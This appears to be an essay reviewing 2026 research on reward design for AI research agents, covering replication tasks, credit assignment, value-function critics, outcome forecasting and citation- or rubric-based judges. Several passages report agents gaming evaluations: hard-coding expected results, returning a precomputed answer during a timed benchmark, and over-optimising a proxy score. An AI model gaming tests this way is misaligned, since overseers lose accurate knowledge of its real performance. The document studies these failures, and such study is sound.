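A graph of required steps is hard to write when there are many reasonable ways to do the work. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) does not use one. Its task collection, Replica, contains 310 tasks from 100 papers on machine learning and its use in science. In each task, the agent gets a paper with one results figure removed and has one hour and a seventh of a high-end AI chip to reproduce the figure. The original experiment is often far too large for these limits, so the agent has to design a smaller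 version that still tests the same claim.

A language model writes a separate rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure, so the criteria don't focus too much on details such as the range of an axis. A second model judges the attempt. It sees the original figure, the agent's code and a full record of the agent's work, and it can rerun the code. It scores how closely the agent's figure matches the original, how well the attempt supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests that claim, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether the agent behaved honestly. The reward is the average of these five scores.

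The judge also divides credit among the agent's turns by giving each turn a weight. The training algorithm multiplies the advantage of every token in a turn by that turn's weight. Suppose an attempt has an advantage of 0.5 and consists of two equally long turns with weights of 1.6 and 0.4. Tokens in the first turn then get an advantage of 0.8, and tokens in the second get 0.2. If the attempt did worse than its group, a higher weight means a larger penalty. The judge assigns the weights after seeing the whole attempt, and they average 1, so the agent can't increase its total by adding more milestones.

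Falck and colleagues used this method to train Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model that directs a much larger coding agent, GPT-5.5, as a tool. According to the judge, Faraday outperformed both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, which it had trained on. It also outperformed both on 60% of the tasks from papers about AI in science, which it had not trained on. Its average score on those tasks was 6% above Claude's and 8% above GPT-5.5's. In the attempts where its lead was largest, Faraday tended to run the mechanism the paper was about, whereas the other agents sometimes wrote the expected result directly into the code.

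These scores come from the judge used to train Faraday, so they need outside support. Falck and colleagues asked experts to rank attempts without knowing which model had made them. The experts put Faraday first in 29 of 41 rankings, but these were all cases in which the judge had given it a clear lead, so they don't show that experts prefer it on average. In a separate test on tasks where the rubric judge disagreed with a simpler one, the experts agreed with the rubric judge 63% of the time, a result that could be due to chance.

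The evidence for dividing credit by turn is also limited. Falck and colleagues introduced it only for the last quarter of training. When they removed it from a late version of the model, training collapsed after about 50 steps, so dividing credit seems to have made training more stable. But the experts ranked whole attempts, so their rankings can't show whether the judge credited the right turns.

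### What if nobody knows the route?

In all three projects, someone had the answer or a working route before the agent started. Hu and colleagues excluded open-ended "improve this" tasks because a program can't generate the correct answer in advance. Xu and colleagues kept a task only if a reference analysis ran and produced findings. Replica gives the agent the most freedom, but each of its papers reports a completed experiment, and the judge can look at the result.

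According to *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), Inherent's own post about Faraday, replication is nevertheless a step towards original work, because papers describe what worked and leave out the earlier failures, so an agent has to explore to fill the gaps. This is plausible for skills such as choosing a small but fair experiment. Falck and colleagues tried to test it by making two altered versions of each of 10 tasks, changing either the dataset or the claim. Faraday beat GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20. But the judge still had a target figure to compare against, and nobody had validated it on such tasks. One altered paper claims that a correction step in a popular training algorithm makes no difference, the opposite of the published finding. If the published finding is right, an experiment run honestly should fail to match the target.

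The detector project has no latent world from which to calculate Φ. The laboratory could write a plan and score the agent on how much of it is complete. Suppose the plan starts with definitions and theorems, as many sensible plans would. Failed attempts in direction B, the theory of sincerity, might then end with an average potential of 0.8, and failed attempts in direction A, with its broken detectors, at 0.1. Under the reward that Hu and colleagues used, the expected rewards are

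A: 0.10 × 1.25 + 0.90 × 0.25 × 0.1 ≈ 0.15
B: 0.01 × 1.25 + 0.99 × 0.25 × 0.8 ≈ 0.21

The agent would learn to choose B, although A succeeds ten times as often, because the plan gives too much credit for work that doesn't bring the goal closer. This can happen even when every theorem is correct and each milestone is rewarded only once.

Reducing the progress bonus can only help in groups with at least one success. With a bonus of 0.05 instead of 0.25, A would earn about 0.11 and B about 0.05, which is the right order. But GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so in a group with no successes, the size of the bonus cancels out and the model trains on Φ alone. At the starting success rate of 3.7%, about three groups in four have no successes. Hu and colleagues point to an experiment in which agents collapsed when they trained only on a potential that didn't match the task. They consider their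 own method safe only because Φ measures exact progress towards a known answer.

Setting the final potential to 0 would restore the theorem's guarantee, and B would no longer be the best policy. It would also give every failed attempt in a group the same score again, which is the problem the laboratory set out to solve.

Step-by-step scoring is still useful for the parts of a research project where the method is known. The laboratory could safely reward the agent for assembling a set of true and false statements, or for reproducing a published detector before trying to improve on it. These tasks are much like those in the three projects above, and an agent that did them faster could try more ideas in six months. But the laboratory would be rewarding the agent for pursuing a direction competently, and would need another way to teach it which direction to choose.

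### When a good theory scores worse at first

Even an accurate measure of present performance can be a poor guide to what will eventually work. Suppose the agent replaces a detector that scores 0.6 with a new design that at first scores 0.4 and eventually reaches 0.9. With γ = 1, the switch receives a reward of −0.2 and the later improvements receive +0.5, for a total of +0.3. An algorithm that adds up all the later rewards will therefore encourage the switch. An algorithm that credits each step only with its immediate effect will discourage it, and so will any algorithm if the attempt ends before the new design catches up with the old one. Copernicus's tables were about as inaccurate as the older ones for decades, so a reward based on accuracy could have taken a long time to favor his system.

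*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how scores change during research-like work. It tested seven leading models on 36 tasks, such as speeding up a program or improving a model, with time limits of 2 to 12 hours and an automatic score for each saved version. On average, Gemini-3.1-Pro's first scored version reached 84% of the model's eventual best score, while GPT-5.5's reached only 45%. Their best scores were nearly the same, at 0.667 and 0.680, so judging the two models by their first versions would have badly underrated GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 also had the most frequent setbacks of the seven models, but its best attempts ranked second overall.

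This doesn't show that the setbacks were necessary, since many were probably ordinary mistakes. The tasks also had expert reference solutions, so the results are weak evidence about goals that nobody has reached. Still, the runs show how an agent can get stuck on a direction that scores well. In some runs, notes from earlier attempts kept the agent close to a solution that small changes could no longer improve. In one task, the agent kept refining Python code until an automatic reminder prompted it to consider a larger change. It then rewrote the program in C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. Li and colleagues judged only three of the 252 best solutions they examined to be new approaches.

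A laboratory could avoid punishing setbacks by using the best score so far as the potential. Li and colleagues do something similar when they measure how quickly an agent finds a strong solution. In the example above, the agent would then lose no reward when it switched designs and its score fell from 0.6 to 0.4. But it would also gain no reward until the new design passed 0.6, so it would get no encouragement when it was most likely to give up. A best-so-far score also permanently rewards a lucky result or a successful cheat. In one of the runs, Gemini-3.1-Pro computed an answer during an untimed warm-up and returned the stored copy during the timed test. Its score rose by 0.62, although the program it was supposed to speed up was no faster.

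The potential that would solve both problems is the agent's chance of reaching the goal from its current state with its remaining budget. It could rise when the agent adopts a better design, even while that design still scores 0.4. It would stay flat when the agent shows that the twin-prime conjecture follows from an equally hard conjecture. Checking completed work can't determine this chance, because it depends on work the agent hasn't done yet, so a model would have to learn to forecast it.

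## Can a model learn to forecast which direction will pay off?

A *value function* forecasts the reward still to come from a given state if the agent goes on as it usually does. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the value of a state is the agent's chance of succeeding from there. A laboratory can train a model to make this forecast by saving the agent's notes at several points in each project, waiting for the result, and teaching the model to predict the result from the notes. If 10% of projects that began with a month of broken detectors succeeded, and 1% of those that began with a month of theorems about sincerity, the model should learn to predict about 0.10 for the first kind and about 0.01 for the second. Nobody at the laboratory has to be able to recognise promising early work, but the method requires many finished projects.

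*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that value functions' estimates become heavily biased when tasks are long and rewards are rare. This is one reason developers of language-model agents turned to methods such as GRPO, which don't use value functions. In October 2026, Samanta, Efroni and colleagues at Meta, Columbia University and Tel Aviv University applied a value function to research agents in *Learning What to Investigate Next*. Their value function makes a forecast only at the points where the agent decides what to do next.

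### One decision counts as one action

The MIRA system divides the work between an outer loop and an executor. The outer loop reads a summary of the project so far and either ends the project or writes a *work order*, which sets an objective, suggests an approach and gives criteria for judging whether the investigation succeeded. The executor, a coding agent that starts afresh each time, carries out the work order. It may write programs and run many experiments before it saves its results and a handover note to the project's files. A fixed procedure then summarises the updated files and the outer loop decides again, up to 20 times per project in the training experiments.

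Samanta and colleagues count each decision and the reasoning behind it as one action, and treat everything the executor does as the environment's response. The training algorithm therefore divides credit among at most 20 actions, however long the experiments take. It adjusts only the text of the decisions, which made up about a quarter of what the outer loop and the executor wrote during training.

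This division of labour helps even without training. On 30 difficult olympiad-style proof problems, GPT-5.5 averaged 67.1% when it answered directly, while MIRA, using the same model, scored 100% in each of three trials. But most of the gap disappeared when Samanta and colleagues made the other set-ups write as much as MIRA did. Much of MIRA's advantage therefore came from working longer.

### How a failed experiment earns credit

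After each investigation, the environment gives the agent's work a quality score between 0 and 1. If q̄_t is the best score up to and including decision t, the reward for that decision is the improvement:

r_t = q̄_t − q̄_(t−1)

The rewards from decision t to the last decision, T, add up to the total improvement still to come:

G_t = r_t + … + r_T = q̄_T − q̄_(t−1)

A *critic* reads the same summary as the outer loop, written o_t, and forecasts this total:

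V(o_t) = E[G_t | o_t]

The critic is a language model that assigns a probability to each of eleven answers, from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. Its forecast is the average of these answers, weighted by their probabilities. After a project ends, training moves the probabilities towards the improvement that followed.

The critic's forecasts before and after an investigation show how much better or worse it went than expected:

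δ_t = r_t + V(o_(t+1)) − V(o_t)

The forecast after the last decision is 0, because no more reward can follow. Apart from a correction for updates to the critic during a project, the advantage used to train the decision is

A_t = δ_t + λA_(t+1), where λ = 1 − 1/(20T)

Suppose an agent working on the detector project makes three decisions, starting from a quality of 0.2. The numbers are invented.

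| Decision | Best quality afterwards | Reward r | Forecast before | δ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look for the signal in the model's last layer and find none | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | +0.15 | +0.20 |
| 2. Train a detector on the middle layers | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.35 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| 3. Tune that detector | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The first experiment failed and earned no reward, but it ruled out the last layer. The critic had learned that projects that have ruled this out tend to improve more, so its forecast rose from 0.20 to 0.35. As a result, the failed experiment has the largest advantage of the three decisions. The tuning in the third decision improved the detector, but by less than the critic had forecast, so training makes that choice slightly less likely.

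This credit depends little on how the forecast changed after the first decision. With three decisions, λ is about 0.98, so the first advantage is almost exactly G₁ − V(o₁), or 0.4 − 0.2. If the agent had spent the first decision on an irrelevant theorem and then made the same gains, the theorem would have received nearly the same credit. Training would separate the two only over many projects, because gains would follow the useful experiment more often. With a smaller λ, the credit would depend more on the change in the forecast and less on what happened later, but errors in the forecast would then distort the training.

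MIRA also calculates none of this until a project ends, so the laboratory would still wait six months with a six-month project. The critic mainly supplies the baseline that GRPO gets from running a group of attempts at the same task, which lets the laboratory learn something from a single attempt.

### How accurate are the forecasts?

Samanta and colleagues tested the method in four environments. In the first, the agent looks for an equation that fits scientific data. In the second, it designs experiments in a simulated world to find an unknown physical law. In the third, it tries to improve a neural-network design from a published paper. In the fourth, called BNLearn, it tries to work out which of 14 to 34 variables directly influence which others.

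Each environment has a *proxy evaluation*, which is easy to run and supplies the quality scores during research, and a *gold evaluation*, which scores only the final submission. For the equations, for example, the agent can see the data used in the proxy evaluation but not the data used in the gold evaluation.

Each critic trained on 50 projects and then forecast the progress of 50 others on different tasks. A critic that made one forecast per decision had a root mean squared error 0.110 lower, on the 0-to-1 scale, than a similar critic trained to forecast at every token of the decision. This large difference supports treating the decision as the natural unit.

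Experience from other environments also helped. Samanta and colleagues trained a critic on three environments, then gave it five projects from the fourth. Its error was 0.053 lower than a critic's that had seen only those five projects. This matters for long research because a laboratory may have only a handful of finished projects of the right kind. But all four environments used the same agent and the same 20-decision limit, so the result doesn't show that a critic could learn from day-long projects and forecast six-month ones.

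### Did better forecasts lead to better research?

Samanta and colleagues then used the forecasts to train the outer loop. Some versions used separate models for the critic and the outer loop, while MIRA-AC trained one model to do both jobs, because learning to recognise promising evidence might also help it decide what to do. They also compared training on the gains in proxy quality described above with training on a single reward for success in the gold evaluation.

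The table gives the gold results, out of 100, for the 27-billion-parameter model they trained. For neural-network designs, the figure is how often the trained agent's design beat the untrained agent's.

| Training | Equations solved | Physical laws solved | Network designs: wins | Causal graphs solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 8 | – | 76 |
| Final success, token-level critic | 55 | 9 | 49 | 79 |
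| Final success, decision-level critic | 58 | 9 | 43 | 82 |
| Final success, MIRA-AC | 65 | 6 | 49 | 56 |
| Proxy gains, token-level critic | 55 | 6 | 49 | 63 |
| Proxy gains, decision-level critic that outputs one number | 50 | 6 | 46 | 84 |
| Proxy gains, decision-level critic with eleven answers | 59 | 8 | 53 | 76 |
| Proxy gains, MIRA-AC | 60 | 10 | 58 | 48 |
| Proxy gains, MIRA-AC trained on the first three environments together | 63 | 10 | 55 | 84 |

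The agent in the last row did better than the untrained agent in all four environments, but most of these gains are small enough to be luck. Chance alone would produce at least 55 wins in 100 comparisons about 18% of the time, and solving 10 physical laws instead of 8 is very weak evidence of improvement. The rise from 50 to 63 equations is more convincing, but still borderline if we treat the two sets of runs as independent.

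The drop in MIRA-AC's causal discovery results is the change least likely to be luck. When it trained only on that task, the number of graphs it solved fell from 76 to 48. A misleading proxy can't easily explain this, because in BNLearn the proxy and the gold evaluation compare the agent's answer with the same hidden graph. The agent also didn't trade exact answers for better partial ones, since its average partial score fell too, from 0.967 to 0.906. MIRA-AC also did badly on causal graphs when it trained on final success, while the versions with a separate decision-level critic never solved fewer than 76. This suggests that combining the two jobs in one model hurt performance, but Samanta and colleagues trained each version only once, so another run might have turned out differently.

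The MIRA-AC agent trained on the other three environments solved 84 causal graphs without having practiced choosing investigations for them. Its critic had already seen causal-discovery projects, so the environment wasn't entirely new. Still, this is the study's best evidence that an agent can learn something general about choosing investigations.

Another model, GPT-5.5, compared 400 pairs of projects by this agent and the untrained one without being told which was which. It found a test that could distinguish between competing ideas in 28.0% of the trained agent's projects, up from 16.8% of the untrained agent's. The trained agent also kept trying minor variations of an unproductive idea less often, in 18.8% of projects rather than 33.5%. In one physics task, both agents had a plausible law but hadn't determined how the force depended on one property of the second particle. The trained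 agent varied only that property, found the law and scored 1.000. The untrained agent stopped after five investigations and scored 0.005.

The agent also learned some bad habits from training on the proxy. In a chemistry task, the trained agent wrote in a work order that its formula might fail on new data because it relied on the largest value in the sample. It then refined the formula until its proxy error was more than a thousand times smaller, submitted it and scored 0. The untrained agent submitted a simpler equation and scored 0.9998. In another physics task, the trained agent found an inverse-square law early, then used the rest of its experiments to raise a visible measure of data quality. It scored 0.00085, while the untrained agent confirmed the law and scored 1.000. The critic could not have prevented these mistakes, because it had learned to forecast the same proxy the agent was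 trained on.

### What the forecast leaves out

The value function estimates what the current agent is likely to achieve, and a better researcher might achieve much more from the same position. Suppose the agent always abandons a detector after three failures, but direction A usually needs ten attempts. The critic will learn to assign A a value near zero, which is accurate for this agent. If the laboratory then uses this forecast to steer the agent away from A, it will collect no new projects in A that could correct the forecast, even after the agent has become more persistent.

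MIRA's critic also doesn't compare possible next steps. It gives one forecast for the project as it stands, whereas a laboratory choosing between A and B needs a forecast for each. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) defines the missing quantity for agents that use software tools:

V*(s_t, a) = Pr(y = 1 | s_t, a)

Here y is 1 if the agent completes the task, and a is the tool call it is considering. This is harder to learn because a single attempt shows only what followed from the call the agent made, so the method trains on comparisons between choices. But a tool call is a much smaller choice than a research direction, and comparing two directions could require running two complete projects.

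The evidence for MIRA is also limited in scale. Each version trained on 100 projects, except the one that combined three environments, which trained on 300 and received only 49 updates to its decision-making. For equations, physical laws and causal graphs, the tests were fresh attempts at the training tasks, so they provide little evidence about performance on new problems of the same kind. Samanta and colleagues haven't tried investigations that each last hours or days.

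All four environments also provide a numerical score after every investigation. The detector project could get such scores for direction A by testing each detector on a few available models. A general theory of sincerity cannot be scored this way until someone builds a detector from it. The laboratory could instead train the critic on final success, but the critic would then have very few successes to learn from.

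### Predicting results from published research

Published papers are a much larger source of finished work. They report thousands of comparisons between methods, and a model can learn from these to predict which method will perform better before anyone runs the experiment.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of ideas that conference papers had compared on the same tests. They described each idea without its results and asked language models which one had won on more of the tests. Leading models did no better than guessing. The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. The trained model chose correctly for 77% of 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff.

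They also asked 25 experts in language research to judge 45 of the pairs, with five experts voting on each. The experts got 48.9% right, which is about chance, and the system got 64.4%. The best expert on each topic, chosen after the results were in, reached 60.0%, two pairs fewer than the system. On 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas, where researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea, the system got 63.6% right. Guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this result is encouraging but not conclusive.

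One of their robustness tests is relevant to unproductive abstraction. The system was right 81.6% of the time when the winning idea emphasized new conceptual frameworks more than the losing one, but only 61.2% of the time when the losing idea emphasized them more. That is still better than guessing, but the system seems to have some of the same bias as the reviewer who preferred direction B. The gap was smaller for advanced mathematics, at 79.7% and 73.8%.

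A small model may be enough if it is trained for the task. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards. It reached 77.1% accuracy, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. A version that explained its choices reached 71.35%. With reinforcement learning alone, that version earned the reward with incomplete reasoning, so the researchers first trained it on worked examples. The main test was easier than a real forecast in one respect, because the training and test ideas came from the same years.

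Forecasts of this quality can still save a lot of work if an experiment then tests them. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, found that models given a report on the data picked the better of two machine-learning programs 61.5% of the time. Their agent used these predictions to decide what to run, then checked the results. It reached good solutions six times as fast as agents that ran everything, and its results were 6% better. *MLE-World* (2026) trains a model to predict other outcomes as well, including whether a program will crash and what score it will get. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) cites evidence that records of past experiments improve such predictions, which supports MIRA's practice of showing the critic the project's own history.

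Predictions are much less accurate in the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Some are multiple choice, and others require a number or an explanation. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%.

The experts were much better than the models at knowing when to trust their own forecasts. They got about 80% right on questions they thought someone could answer without doing the experiment, and about 5% on those they thought nobody could. The models scored about 20% whether or not they thought a question could be answered that way. They did better on the questions that the experts had rated as predictable, so a laboratory could ask people which of the models' forecasts to rely on, even when those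 people can't make better forecasts themselves. Zheng and colleagues report that models' confidence was a good guide to accuracy in machine learning, so how well models judge their own forecasts may depend on the field.

If a forecaster could pick the better of directions A and B 77% of the time, the laboratory's chance of success would be 0.77 × 10% + 0.23 × 1% ≈ 7.9%, compared with 5.5% for a coin flip and 3.7% for the reviewer who favoured B. At 61.5% accuracy, it would be about 6.5%. But these accuracies come from comparisons in which both ideas led to a working method and a score. If the laboratory pursues direction B, it may spend six months on a theory that never gets that far, and papers rarely report such projects. The large collections of records on theoretical work mostly show what other people thought of it.

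## Can expert judgement or citations serve as the reward?

Opinions about research are plentiful and can arrive early, though they don't show whether the research will reach its goal. Researchers cite papers they find useful, and supervisors criticise students' plans before anyone runs an experiment. A laboratory could train a *judge*, a model that predicts these opinions, and use it to reward an agent in the first week of a project. This would help only if more promising research directions tend to receive more favourable opinions.

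### Learning from citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a judge on citations, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. They built 720,341 pairs of papers from 2.1 million preprints published up to 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had significantly more citations.

The judge reads both papers' titles, abstracts and dates, writes out its reasoning, and picks the paper it predicts will have more citations. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Because the answer can be checked against citation counts, Tong and colleagues could train the judge with GRPO, much as developers train models on mathematics.

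The table gives the accuracy of the 30-billion-parameter judge. An answer counted as correct only if the judge chose the right paper in both orders of presentation, so a model that guessed randomly and independently each time would score 25%.

| Test | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers up to 2024, all fields | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Papers from 2025, all fields | 71.7 | 83.1 |
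| Mathematics, after training on computer science only | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Physics, after training on computer science only | 64.4 | 70.9 |
| Other fields, after training on computer science only | 63.9 | 71.2 |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8 | 88.5 |
| Online attention to papers | 78.1 | 86.3 |

The judge was as accurate on papers from the following year as on papers from the training period. It generalised less well to other fields. In physics, a judge trained only on computer science scored about ten points lower than one trained on all fields, which reached 81.2%. The trained judge roughly matched GPT-5.4, which scored 81.6% on the main test without special training for the task.

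A judge might do well just by recognising the style of famous research groups. To test this, Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same faculty member and, separately, papers on closely matched topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points, so the judge had learned more than how to recognise those styles.

They then used a smaller version of the judge to train a model that proposes ideas. The model receives the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes several follow-up ideas. The judge compares every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

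Three leading language models, voting by majority, preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter model's idea to the untrained model's for 81.5% of the papers. For papers published after the training period, the figure was 83.0%. When Tong and colleagues used the same small judge before its citation training, the resulting model still won 73.0% and 70.5% of the comparisons, respectively. Rewarding ideas that a language model liked, without using citations, was therefore enough to produce most of the gain over 50%. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so the experiment doesn't show that the trained model's ideas work better.

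### What citations miss

Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as its expected citations over an unlimited future, but they can train only on the citations it has so far. For a paper from 2025, that is less than two years of citations.

Suppose one paper gets 30 citations in each of its first two years and none afterwards. Another gets 3 a year for a decade, then 50 a year for the next decade. The first paper leads 60 to 6 after two years, but the second leads 530 to 60 after twenty. A judge trained on two-year counts would learn to prefer the first. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some influential papers receive few citations at first, and suggest modelling how citations change over time.

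The delay can be much longer than two years. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, and biologists largely overlooked them until 1900. A laboratory could limit its judge's training to papers old enough for such delays to have passed, but the judge would then learn what made research influential decades ago, which may be a poor guide to a field as young as the study of neural networks.

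Citations may also favour familiar work. Many people are already writing papers on a popular method and can cite a paper that improves it, whereas a paper that opens a new line of work gets few citations until other people join in. Comparing papers from the same field and year doesn't remove this advantage. Tong and colleagues' main tests don't separate unusual papers from conventional ones, so they don't show how strongly the judge favours conventional work.

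In one of their examples, the judge correctly predicts that a paper on a training algorithm will get more citations than one on generating training data. Its reasons include practical relevance, "citation momentum" and the expectation that algorithms stay useful for longer. These are sensible reasons to expect citations, but they have little to do with whether either line of work will reach a particular goal. The judge's 86.3% accuracy at predicting online attention also suggests part of what it learned is what makes a paper popular.

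An agent with a stated goal needs a more specific reward than popularity. Hundreds of papers about honesty in AI could cite a general theory of sincerity even if none of them produced a working detector. Citations are probably more useful for identifying topics that many researchers will use than for choosing between two routes to one result.

### Criteria taken from finished papers

A reward can track the goal more closely if the judge has a list of what a good plan for that goal must contain. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had language models extract such lists from published papers. For each of 6,872 machine-learning papers, one model wrote the research goal as it stood before the work began and the criteria that a valid plan should meet. A second model selected the best version and kept ten criteria.

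One goal is to find a way to improve the documentation that language models read before using software tools. Half the criteria repeat requirements in the goal, such as full automation. The others cover things that aren't in the goal, including trial and error and a rule for when to stop revising. The agent is given only the goal, while the grader also gets the criteria and a summary of the paper's solution. This makes grading a plan easier than writing one, so a frozen copy of the starting model can serve as the grader.

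The grader also checks the part of the plan that addresses each criterion against seven general guidelines, such as whether it is specific, well justified and economical. A criterion counts only if the grader finds no violation. The reward is

reward = criteria satisfied / total criteria − penalty

where the penalty applies if the plan is longer than 750 words or lacks the required format. Without a limit, plans grew much longer during training, because a longer plan is more likely to touch on every criterion.

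Goel and colleagues used this reward to train a 30-billion-parameter model with GRPO, then asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare its plans with those of the untrained model. Three experts judged the plans for each of 100 goals, at 45 minutes per comparison, or 225 hours in total. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons. When all three agreed, they chose the trained model's plan 31 times and the untrained model's twice. According to the abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, experts also preferred the trained model's plans to those of Grok-4-Thinking, a much larger model, for 59.6% of goals.

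The experts thought the trained model's plans were sounder and more likely to lead to good results, but harder to carry out. The trained model won only 43.7% of comparisons on clarity and 36.4% on feasibility, which covered unnecessary steps and complexity. The grader had also overrated how economical the plans were. Its scores for economy rose during training, while those from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model that Goel and colleagues used as a check, fell. Overcomplicated plans are less promising because an agent with a fixed budget may never finish them.

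Other results suggest that the model learned general planning habits more than judgement about particular directions. Goel and colleagues trained separate models on medical papers and on preprints from eight quantitative subjects. A jury of three language models rated the medical model's plans for the preprints' goals above those of the model trained on the preprints. Goel and colleagues suspect that the preprints were of lower quality because not all had passed peer review. Even if that explains the result, a model can apparently learn to add suitable comparisons and controls without knowing much about which idea will work.

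The criteria also contain hindsight, because a model wrote them from a completed paper that showed which approach the researchers had chosen and what they thought had mattered. Experts rated 84% of the criteria as necessary for a good plan, but the rest could penalise a valid plan that takes a different approach. The detector project has no finished paper, so someone would have to write the criteria without knowing what the solution looks like.

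### A separate reward for each stage

A single score for a whole proposal doesn't show whether a weak proposal started from the wrong problem or handled the right one badly. *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training three agents separately. A gap finder reads closely related papers and identifies a limitation they share. An innovator looks for a mechanism that solved a similar difficulty in another field. A report writer turns the idea into a full proposal, including predictions and the results that would refute them.

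For example, search engines save time by quickly retrieving a rough list of pages and then ranking only those pages carefully. Recommendation systems can use the same method. The gap finder would identify slow ranking as a problem in existing recommendation systems, and the innovator would suggest borrowing the method from web search.

To obtain training data, Liu and colleagues had a language model divide published papers into a problem, a challenge, a gap, an intuition and a proposal. They trained the agents on 14,500 methodology papers from 2026, and the agents received only the problem and the challenge. The reward for each agent compares its output with the corresponding part of the original paper:

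rubric score = g × (quality + agreement with the paper + citation overlap) / 3

reward = 0.85 × rubric score + 0.15 × score for following the rules

Here g is 1 if the output passes a set of validity checks and 0 otherwise. The quality score comes from a model that doesn't see the original paper. Agreement covers decisions such as the proposed method and how to evaluate it, and citation overlap measures whether the agent cites the same papers.

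This arrangement credits the right stage more reliably, but it also rewards the agent for making the same choices as earlier researchers. Suppose an original proposal scores 0.9 for quality, 0.2 for agreement and 0.1 for citation overlap, giving it a rubric score of 0.4. A rougher proposal that scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5 would get 0.6 because it is closer to the published paper. Liu and colleagues also removed all experimental results from the reference proposals, so the reward doesn't depend on how well the original method performed. The agents therefore learn which directions researchers pursued, including any that turned out to be barely worth the effort.

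The trained system scored 14.0% higher on a combined measure of novelty and proposal quality than the best open-source alternative running on the same 27-billion-parameter model. Most of the advantage came from novelty. It also scored 5.9% higher than a system built on Claude Opus 4.8. But Liu and colleagues built their system from the same model that judged the proposals, and language-model judges sometimes prefer their own writing. Nobody had carried out the proposals being scored, which was also true of the ideas produced by training on citations.

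### Repeated feedback in words

Experts can judge a plan for a goal that nobody has reached, but they are too slow to score every attempt during training. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied how to make better use of each expert review. In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 1,000-word plans for the first experiment in an AI alignment project, using a set of about 360 project proposals from two research fellowships. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, took the place of a human expert. Haiku also graded the plans during training, as a proxy for that expert.

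Training against the proxy improves the plans at first, but eventually the expert's scores fall while the proxy's keep rising, which is called *over-optimisation*. Ye and Benton therefore had the expert score 100 plans after every 50 training steps. If the expert's scores had fallen significantly, they stopped training and collected new written feedback. A strong model turned this feedback into new grading criteria for the proxy, and training resumed.

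Rewriting the criteria recovered about 35% of the improvement that Haiku made when it trained directly on the expert's scores, and it needed one-thirtieth as many expert reviews. However, training against the original proxy and stopping at the best point recovered 39%, so the new criteria didn't help.

Training the proxy on the expert's written reports worked much better. The proxy first learned from 3,000 reviews and then from 1,500 more after every 250 steps, without waiting for over-optimisation. This achieved the whole improvement from direct training with a tenth as many reviews. In a separate experiment on short stories, a proxy that learned only from the expert's numerical scores became over-optimised within 200 steps in every round. Proxies that learned from the written feedback took longer to become over-optimised, even when Ye and Benton left out the scores. The expert's reasons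 for liking a story seem to have helped the proxy judge new ones.

A laboratory would still need 2,250 hours of expert time for the initial 3,000 reviews, at 45 minutes each. That is ten times as long as Goel and colleagues' whole study. Human experts may also disagree with one another more than repeated reviews by a single model do.

Ye and Benton also assume that the expert is right. Their method is useful when good judgement is available but scarce. Early research is often a *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task*, one that has no clear criteria for success and that humans judge with systematic errors. If experts overrate elegant theories, a proxy that copies their judgement perfectly will do the same.

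### Do experienced researchers agree?

Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE*, measured how closely AI safety researchers agree on which proposals are good, and whether models can predict their preferences. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 empirical research proposals and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

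Researchers who scored the same two proposals agreed on the better one only 53% of the time before discussion and 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only among revised judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence, and these made up fewer than one in five comparisons.

The final benchmark contains 92 comparisons in which a confident researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart after discussion. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Much of the rise from 53% to 77% comes from leaving out the difficult choices, which an agent choosing a direction would still face.

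Models did much worse. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at its lowest. The other frontier models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had scores that chance could explain. With only 92 overlapping comparisons, even Fable's lead is uncertain.

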